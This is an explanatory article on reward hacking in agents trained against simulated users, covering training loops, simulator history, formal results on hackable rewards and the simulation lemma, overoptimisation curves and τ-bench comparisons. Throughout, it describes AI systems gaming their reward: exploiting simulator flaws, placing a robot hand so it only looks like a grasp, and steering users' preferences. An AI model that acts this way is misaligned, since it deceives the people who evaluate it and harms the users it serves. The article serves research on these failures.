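# Reward hacking when the reward comes from simulated people

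## How an agent is trained on simulated people

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a trained AI system raises its score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure. Developers of chat assistants, tutoring programs and customer-service systems often use a computer model to play the user during training, and some researchers have used such models to simulate whole populations. When the score depends on these simulated people, the system learns whatever behaviour raises its score with them. Much of that behaviour may also work on real people, but some of it works only because the model is wrong about people, and some works on real people for reasons no one would defend.

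Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

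The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, today usually a neural network, that takes in the current situation and puts out the next action. For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward after the first action and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The designers' hopes affect the policy only so far as the rewards reflect them.

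### The training loop

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly standard training loop for chat assistants. Each practice conversation starts from an intent, a short description of what the user wants, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The researchers drew these intents from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model playing the user receives the intent and writes a message. The assistant sees the message but never the intent, so it has to work out what the user wants from what they type, as it would with a real person. It replies, the simulated user responds, and they continue until the simulated user ends the conversation or has had five turns.

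Two other language models, the judges, then read the whole conversation and the intent, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward for the entire conversation. A learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's network to make conversations like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next round begins.

The simulated user in this loop greatly affects what the assistant learns, even though it assigns no scores, because it determines what happens next. Suh and colleagues point out that, in reinforcement learning terms, the user is the environment's transition function, the rule that turns the present state and the agent's action into the next state. A physics engine does the same job for a simulated robot. Bernard and Balog (2024) formalize this in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*. Their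 reward depends on the state of the dialogue, the agent's action, the user's action and the resulting state, so the best policy for one kind of user may not be the best for another, even when the scoring rules are identical. When Suh and colleagues kept the judges and the starting model fixed and changed only the simulated user, the resulting assistants differed in quality.

A simulated person can take part in the interaction while someone or something else scores the agent. For a coding assistant, the score may depend only on whether the finished program works, as Lin and Tomlin (2025) observe in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*. But the simulated person can also provide the score. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from an external judge model with rewards directly from the simulated user. The assistants rewarded by the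 simulated user satisfied more checklist items on a standard benchmark, and training them took much less computation, which makes combining the roles attractive. The risk is that an assistant that finds a way to persuade the simulated user can raise its own score, with no second model to check it.

In the remaining role, the simulated person belongs to a population whose welfare the designers measure. The agent may never talk to anyone. For example, it might set a tax rate, and a few thousand simulated households then decide how much to work and what to buy. A formula computes the reward from their incomes. No simulated person rates the agent, so the reward depends entirely on how the households react and what the formula counts.

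### Why developers simulate people, and how

The idea of simulating users goes back to research on information retrieval in the 1970s, according to Bernard and Balog, and reached dialogue systems a few decades later. It became a training method in the 2000s with spoken dialogue systems, such as programs that let a caller book a flight by voice. The dialogue manager, the component that chooses the system's next action, traditionally followed a strategy that experts wrote by hand. They built a few alternatives, tested them on many real users and refined the best one, which was slow and expensive. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) repeats an older description of this work as "an art, rather than a science".

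Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, proposed treating dialogue design as an optimisation problem. With some added assumptions, a dialogue can be described as a Markov decision process, a series of states in which the next state depends only on the present one and on the action taken. Algorithms for finding good policies in such processes already existed, but they needed a lot of experience to learn from.

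Collections of recorded real calls were far too small to cover the possible states and strategies. A recording also shows only how people responded to the system they were using. If no existing system ever asked for the date and the destination in the same question, the recordings cannot show how callers would respond to it. Several research groups therefore worked in two phases, which Schatzmann and colleagues describe in their survey. The groups first fitted a statistical model of the caller to the recordings. They then let the dialogue manager practise against that model for as many calls as it needed, including with strategies that no recorded system had used.

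Much the same reasons hold today. Suh and colleagues cite scale and cost, and add safety, since training on a simulator spares people from dealing with a half-trained model. Lin and Tomlin add that reinforcement learning has done well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but extending it to tutoring or selling requires someone to tutor or sell to.

Simulated people can be built in several ways. The simplest is for a programmer to write rules. The best-known example, the agenda-based simulator of 2007, keeps the user's goals on a stack and manages them with hand-written rules, according to the review of the field in *MUSE* (2026), a paper on simulating Chinese-speaking users. Another way is to imitate recorded behaviour. An early statistical model counted how often each user response followed each system action and reproduced those frequencies. Suh and colleagues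 took a loosely similar approach, training a language model further on what WildChat's users had typed to produce a fine-tuned simulator. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) dates the first probabilistic user models to 1997, a decade before the agenda-based simulator, so the field did not move simply from rules to learning.

The most common way to simulate a person at present is to instruct a general language model to act as one. Such a role-playing simulator needs no recordings of real people. Its instructions typically contain a goal (exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size) and a manner (be concise), and sometimes a persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers.

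Each method has its own weakness. Rules cover only what their author thought of. A model fitted to recordings has the least data for cases where a new agent does something that no recorded system did, yet trying new things is the purpose of training. A role-playing simulator starts from a model trained to be helpful. Lin and Tomlin argue that a simulated patient therefore volunteers every symptom that a real one might forget or keep quiet about.

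### Reward hacking, from physics to people

The score used in training is the proxy reward, and the outcome it stands for is the true reward. An agent hacks the reward when it raises the proxy reward in a way that doesn't improve the true reward, or lowers it. People also do this. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies another's homework and gets the mark without learning the material.

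Many of the classic cases of reward hacking come from simulators of physical objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers earned the reverse. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought the agents would learn no further strategies. But after 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter.

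Box surfing was possible because of a shortcut in the simulation. An agent could apply a force to its own body even when it wasn't standing on the ground, so it could stand on a box, grip it, and carry it along. This wouldn't work in the real world. The scoring rule was the same as in any game of hide-and-seek, and the flaw was in the simulated world. Dharna and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that exploit a flawed score from agents that exploit a flawed environment, though they admit that the line is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task.

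Physics engines, like simulated callers, are popular because they often run much faster than real time, but the engines rarely match the world exactly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which an automated search exploited the mismatch. In one, simulated swimming creatures gained energy they should not have had by quickly twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated motion step by step with a simple method whose errors added up when the movement was fast. That search was an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds the best-scoring designs, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. Not every surprising strategy is a hack, however. AlphaGo, a program trained with reinforcement learning, startled expert Go players in 2016 with its famous move 37. Krakovna and colleagues place such discoveries and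 hacks on one spectrum, with no objective way to draw the line between them.

Faults can be harder to find and repair in a simulated person than in a simulated box. Engineers know how a box should move on a floor, so one who sees an agent surfing on it can find the fault and repair it. They have no such standard for how a customer or a pupil should behave. Bernard and Balog stress that nobody can observe a real user's policy directly; researchers can only compare the dialogues that real and simulated users produce. If the simulated person is a neural network, there may also be no single faulty line of code to repair. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which an agent practised inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom and found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game.

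Unlike a box, a user also has preferences, which define the agent's goal and which the agent could alter. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a traffic system could earn high reward by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. Real people can also be fooled. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, human evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The resulting policy placed the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. A perfect simulation of those evaluators would have been fooled too.

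### An early case, and four sources of the gap

Reward hacking on simulated people is nearly as old as the training method. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues fitted three statistical models of a caller to 697 recorded dialogues with travel-booking systems. They trained a dialogue manager against each model to obtain and confirm a flight's origin, destination, date and time. The dialogue manager lost one point for each turn it took and gained 20 for a completed booking. Ignoring discounting, a booking was therefore worth 15 points if it took five system turns and 10 if it took ten.

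Each trained policy beat the hand-written systems when the researchers tested it on the simulated caller it had trained with. On a somewhat different scale, used only for evaluation, even the policy from the crudest caller model scored 129.9, against 108.2 for the best hand-written system. This comparison favours the trained policies, because their scores came from simulated callers and the hand-written systems' scores came from real ones. But all the trained policies opened the call by asking for all four facts at once. On average they asked for over 90% of the missing facts in a turn, while the hand-written systems asked for between 24% and 43%. Calls with fewer turns scored higher, and none of the simulated callers reacted badly to being asked for so much at once. The researchers expected that real callers would more often be misunderstood or hang up, but they ran no live trial to confirm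 this.

When the policies were tested on simulated callers from the other models, the one trained on the crudest model fell to 62.9. It had learned to repeat a detail back to the caller and wait. The crude model tended to answer, because callers in the recordings had often answered turns that contained such a repetition. The crude model could not learn that a repetition without a question may get no answer. The more refined callers mostly stayed silent, so the policy wasted many turns.

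In both habits, the simulated caller acted in a way a real caller probably would not. This is one of four sources of a gap between proxy and true reward, and one imagined case can illustrate all four. Suppose an online shop trains a sales assistant on simulated customers. The proxy reward combines completed sales with the satisfaction rating each simulated customer leaves. The true reward depends on whether real customers are glad they bought what they did.

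A *behaviour error* occurs when the simulated person acts as real people would not. For example, a simulated customer accepts the first decent coffee machine on offer, so the assistant never learns to ask how much cleaning the buyer will put up with. Lin and Tomlin describe a role-playing simulator that shops for an espresso machine this way. A *judgement error* occurs when the simulated person rates the assistant's work as real people would not, as when the customer gives top marks to a two-page comparison of pump pressures that a real shopper would close unread. A *scoring gap* occurs when the score leaves out something that matters, such as machines being returned a week later, and it can exist even if the simulated customers are flawless. A *shared weakness* is a flaw that the simulator has copied correctly from real people. For example, both simulated and real customers hurry to pay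 when the assistant claims that only two machines are left.

The sources can overlap, most obviously when one over-agreeable model both plays the customer and assigns the score. They are still worth distinguishing, because a test with real customers exposes only some of them. If the shop runs that test and keeps the same score, a behaviour error or a judgement error will tend to show up as disappointing results. A scoring gap will not, because the score still leaves out returned machines. A shared weakness may even look like success, because the extra sales are real. To detect either one, the shop has to measure something else, for instance by asking customers a month later whether they would buy the machine again.

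## Why optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Training tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. Behaviours that a simulated customer mistakenly scores too high become more common, and those it scores too low become rarer, so training tends to end with a policy that the simulator overrates. If agents behaved at random instead, occasional errors would do little damage, because they would help some behaviours and hurt others about equally. Simple mathematics shows when training on these errors only makes the score too optimistic, and when it leaves real people worse off than no training at all.

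### The definition of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the proxy reward, and J₂(π) for its expected total under the true reward, both discounted in the usual way. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent could learn some pair of policies π and π′ for which

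J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none, even though cleaning those two is truly worth twice as much. This proxy is hackable because it ranks a worse option above a better one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it ties some options that differ in true value but never reverses their order.

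That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days in ten, it earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and 1.9 true points a day. Cleaning only the attic instead raises the proxy reward to 1 but cuts the true reward to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

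The proof is short for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the agent's expected reward rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under both rewards. Any other policy π therefore has the same true reward as one of these mixtures and the same proxy reward as one of them. If the two values of λ differ, say 0.6 for true reward and 0.4 for proxy reward, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 has a higher proxy reward than π but a lower true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The two values must therefore agree for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all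 policies the same way.

Considering only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward does not rule out hacking. An unhackable pair of rewards that differ non-trivially is guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite. Chat assistants pick their words by probability, so it isn't obvious that they meet this condition. A simulated customer's ratings are therefore almost certainly hackable unless they rank all possible sales assistants exactly as real customers would.

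This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict. One of the pair could be a policy that solves climate change when the agent was supposed to wash dishes. That policy has a high true reward and a low proxy reward, but training would be unlikely to find it. The theorem also compares two rewards in the same environment, so it covers judgement errors and scoring gaps but not behaviour errors, where the simulated people react differently from real ones and the environment itself is wrong.

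### The simulation lemma

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as a policy's performance in simulation minus its performance in reality on the same measure. The gap depends on the policy, so the same simulator can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another. The simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how large the gap can be.

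Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let ε_R be the simulator's largest error in the expected reward, over all situations. Let ε_T be its largest error about what happens next: for each situation, add up the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible next state, and take the worst case. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place. For every policy, the gap is then at most

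ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²),

where γ is the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is also the highest possible total reward. With γ = 0.99 it equals 100. An error in the reward can thus grow in proportion to the number of steps, but an error in behaviour can grow with its square, because one wrong reaction takes the conversation somewhere it would not have gone and everything after that may differ as well.

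Suppose the rewards are exactly right and the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so that ε_T = 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the bound comes to 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee. Lobel and Parr show that the old lemma counts too much, because a simulated conversation that has already left the real path cannot leave it again. They track the share of probability still on the common path, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps, and obtain the exact worst case:

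1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same numbers this is about 50. Their proof that the figure can occur also works for the shop. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each turn in which the customer is still there. Simulated customers never leave, but a real customer has a 1% chance of leaving for good each turn. The discounted total is 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality, although the simulator is right about what happens next 99% of the time. If training finds the best policy for the simulator, that policy's real total can fall short of the best possible real total by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may underrate the policy that is best with real customers and overrate the one that training found.

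The difficulty in using the lemma is that ε_R and ε_T are worst cases over everything that could happen, and no one can measure them. Developers measure the average error on recorded conversations. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the lemma for that situation. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution P has moved from a distribution Q:

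D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that never occurs under Q. Let ε_m be the simulator's average error on the recorded data, measured as a KL divergence. Let ε_π be the largest divergence, in any situation, between the new policy's choice of action and that of the system that collected the data. With R_max for the highest reward per step, the gap is at most

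√2·γ·R_max·√ε_m/(1 − γ)² + 2√2·R_max·√ε_π/(1 − γ)².

Fitting the recordings better shrinks only the part with ε_m. The part with ε_π remains even if the simulator is perfect on all recorded data, and at γ = 0.95 it exceeds the highest possible total reward once ε_π passes about 0.0003. If the new policy does something that the recorded system never did, ε_π is infinite and there is no guarantee. The flight-booking policies that asked callers for nearly everything at once came close to this case.

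Both lemmas give upper limits, so they show that a large gap is possible, not that it will occur. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that optimisation makes a large gap likely. A model can be 99% accurate on average and fail on one crucial step that an agent then learns to visit repeatedly. Suppose one recorded turn in 1,000 contains a certain kind of offer, and the simulated customer's reaction to it is entirely wrong. The average error on the recordings is only 0.1%, but an agent that learns to make the offer in every conversation encounters the error in every conversation.

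Dann and colleagues would therefore choose the simulator M̂ that makes the largest gap over all policies as small as possible:

minimise over M̂ the maximum over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment and V_π is the expected total reward of policy π. By this standard a simulator may be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the reward, such as static on a television in the background. A simulated customer could make the wrong typing mistakes as long as they had no effect on the sale. The researchers also show that finding the policy with the largest gap is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. Ordinary training comes close to solving that problem whenever the errors happen to pay.

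### The best of many candidates

A much simpler model shows how selection acts on errors. In it, a developer has many candidate assistants, gets one score for each from a simulated customer, and keeps the top scorer. Each score is S = V + X, where V is the candidate's true value to real customers and X is the error in its score. The model treats V and X as independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

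The variances add up, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The best score among 100 candidates is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. To find what the winner is truly worth, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With means of zero, a candidate with score s has an expected true value of

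s × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is worth about 1.8.

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The simulator has no bias, since its errors average zero over all 100 candidates, but the winner's error averages 1.8 because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to win. Searching more candidates still raises the winner's true value, which is about 1.1 with 10 candidates, 1.8 with 100 and 2.3 with 1,000. A noisier simulator widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value. If the error's variance is 3 instead of 1, the winner among 100 candidates scores 5.0 but has a true value of about 1.3. Averaging the ratings of many simulated customers reduces the noise, but not the errors that the customers share.

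Now add a rare fault. One candidate in 1,000 uses some trick to which the simulated customer always responds with a score of 10, although real customers hate it and its true value is −5. An ordinary candidate practically never reaches 10, so a faulty one wins whenever it is present. With n candidates, the chance that none is faulty is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 candidates this is 0.368, which leaves a 0.632 chance of at least one fault. The winner's mean true value is then

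0.368 × 2.29 + 0.632 × (−5) = −2.3,

and its mean score is

0.368 × 4.58 + 0.632 × 10 = 8.0.

The same steps give the other rows.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one fault | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

The true value peaks at nearly 1.3 with around 40 candidates. By about 350 candidates it has dropped to zero, so the developer would do as well by picking a candidate at random. The score rises throughout, so the developer can't tell from it when the true value starts to fall.

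Reinforcement learning selects for high reward in a similar way to picking the best of many finished candidates, but it depends less on luck. Once a few practice conversations stumble on a trick that exploits an error in the simulator, their high rewards make the trick more frequent in the next round.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this kind with language models in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they simulated the human evaluators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy model and scored the results with the gold model.

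They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins, as in the worked example. The other method was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so d is about 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold score R, counted from the original model's average, followed these formulas:

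best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects the early gain and β the later decline. Both depend on the method and the proxy model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. For best-of-n, larger proxy models had a smaller β. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

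Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, since in that case true value keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues turned to a classification of Goodhart's law for the explanation. The law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens in 2018:

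- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus something else, and selection picks up both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This is the optimiser's curse, and it looks like the easiest variant to correct, because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can mark them down.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal in the usual range, and optimisation leaves that range. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may favour length far beyond the point where it helps.
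- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't inform anyone.
- *Adversarial*: someone games the measure on purpose, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 too weak for this, and warned that their curves might break down once models were capable of it.

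They attribute the shortfall in the early gain to the regressional variant and most of the decline to the extremal one. The worked example also combines the two: ordinary noise halves the gain, and the rare fault, which occurs where scores are extreme, turns the gain into a loss. The decline in the example is more sudden than d(α − βd) would give because one fault causes all the harm. A real proxy model presumably has many faults of different sizes, some much rarer than others.

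*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to training methods that use no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. So the decline does not depend on having an explicit score to exploit. None of these curves accounts for the gap between the model that plays the evaluator and real people, and Gao and colleagues list this omission as the main limitation of their own.

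### Heavy tails, and errors that favour bad behaviour

In the first version of the worked example, extreme errors were about as rare as extreme true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every t > 0, eᵗˣ·P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. Financial returns are a well-known example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

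Suppose the error X is independent of the true value V, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of V. As the developer demands higher scores, the expected true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average of all candidates, because a huge score is almost always due to a huge error and so carries almost no information about V. If the error is still independent but its tail is at least as thin as the normal distribution's, and V has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

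Kwa and colleagues also show why a common safeguard, keeping a trained policy close to the original one, may fail here. Suppose a policy raises the combined probability of all outcomes scoring above some high threshold t to c/t. This adds roughly c to the average score, however large c is. If the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, such outcomes were not extremely rare to begin with, so the KL divergence from the original policy shrinks towards zero as t grows. A policy can therefore have a very high average score, stay very close to the original, and be no more useful.

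High correlation between score and true value gives little protection against heavy tails. For heavy-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rule of thumb that the top fraction a developer selects should be no smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is that correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, which would look excellent for a simulated customer, the smallest safe fraction is about 48%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

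It is unclear how often heavy tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. But independent light-tailed errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, though they acknowledge that the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier tails.

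The worked example supports the first explanation. Its error never exceeds 15 points, so the tail is light. The harm arises because the error favours a behaviour that real customers hate. If only that changed, and the trick added 10 points to the score of one candidate in 1,000 regardless of true value, the winner would be worth about 1.6 at 100 candidates and 1.0 at 1,000, because a single faulty candidate of average quality would often win. At 100,000 candidates, about 100 would be faulty, the best of them would win, and the true value would return to 1.8. An error independent of true value therefore wastes much of the search, but the damage does not last as the number of candidates grows.

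In fact, an independent error can never make selection by a score threshold worse than a random choice, on average. If the error has nothing to do with true value, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. For optimisation to do harm in this sense, the error must depend on the true value, and several results show how much that can change:

- El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier where the true value is worse. Demanding ever higher scores then drives the expected true value towards minus infinity.
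- Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In one of their cases, low true values go together with large errors, and the expected true value sinks to its minimum. It sinks faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail is no guarantee by itself.
- Kwa and colleagues describe an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, but is present only for mediocre candidates, those with V between −1 and 1. They state that the expected true value then tends to 0 under strict selection. It should tend to 1, since the best of the mediocre candidates pass most easily, but either way further search stops helping.

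Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a formula for normal distributions that makes the condition exact. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, which is negative if worse candidates tend to get more flattering errors. Among candidates with scores above a high threshold m, the expected true value is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is the earlier factor of one half. The true value falls as the score rises only if a + c is negative, which requires the error to have a larger variance than the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule that out by assumption, but it is possible. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each further point of score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point.

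El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a small example with a simulated person. A recommender system offers a user one item per round, represented by a number, and the user answers whether it should have been higher or lower. The system moves its next offer in that direction, and the developer chooses only the step size. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already consumed. The simulated user has the same original taste as the real one, but its taste drifts too slowly because the developer has underestimated how addictive the items are.

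Over 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, the scores from the simulated and the real user had a correlation of 0.8. The best step size for the real user scored 56,539 points. The best one for the simulated user scored 61,099 points with that user but 986 with the real one. One wrong number in an otherwise correct model of a person was enough to cause this collapse, though the scoring formula probably exaggerates it, since one nearly perfect match can earn up to 100,000 points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the result as evidence about real platforms.

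Simulated people may well have errors that depend on true value. Designers of earlier systems avoided behaviour they expected customers to hate, so the recordings used to fit a simulator contain little of it. Such errors are also hard to notice in advance. A small trial with real customers would reveal a covariance so negative that a + c is below zero, because candidates with higher scores would be worse from the start. But the rare fault in the worked example only lowers the correlation between score and true value from 0.71 to 0.65 over all candidates. A developer who tried 100 randomly chosen candidates on real customers would miss the fault nine times out of ten, and would then have good reason to trust the simulator and search through 1,000 candidates.

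## How simulated people differ from real ones

The harm from training depends on which errors the simulator makes. Researchers can look for those errors before training an agent by giving real and simulated people the same task and comparing the results. Some have compared conversations with a customer-service agent, and others have compared responses to surveys and experiments in which the simulated people represent a whole population.

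### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model normally plays the customer. Each of the 165 tasks gives the customer a goal and some constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database and the company's rules. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults living in the United States play the customer instead, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks. After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient it was and how human it seemed. Language models rated the same conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

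The researchers summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores describe behaviour: communication style (such as length and politeness), information pattern (how much customers reveal and how early), clarification (questions, doubt and certainty) and reaction to errors (frustration, accusations and changes of plan). Each score averages several measured rates. If a rate is M for the simulator and H for people, it counts as

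100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal and approaches 0 as one becomes much larger than the other. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 48 points. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, against 29.0% of people's, which gives 7 points.

The outcome score measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its success rate with real ones. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the size of the difference between the two rates at each level, and average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. An average difference of 0.12 gives a score of 88. The rating score is calculated the same way from the average difference between the model's ratings and the person's.

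DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 31 models, with 76.0. Real people, compared with one another across the three groups, scored 92.7.

| Score | Real people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 32.6 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 46.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 44.9 |
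| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 |

Most simulated customers were too easy to serve. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The real participant typed only a name and a postcode when asked, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method together, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns. When something went wrong, people tended to complain or repeat themselves, whereas GPT-4o changed its plan more often (in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people).

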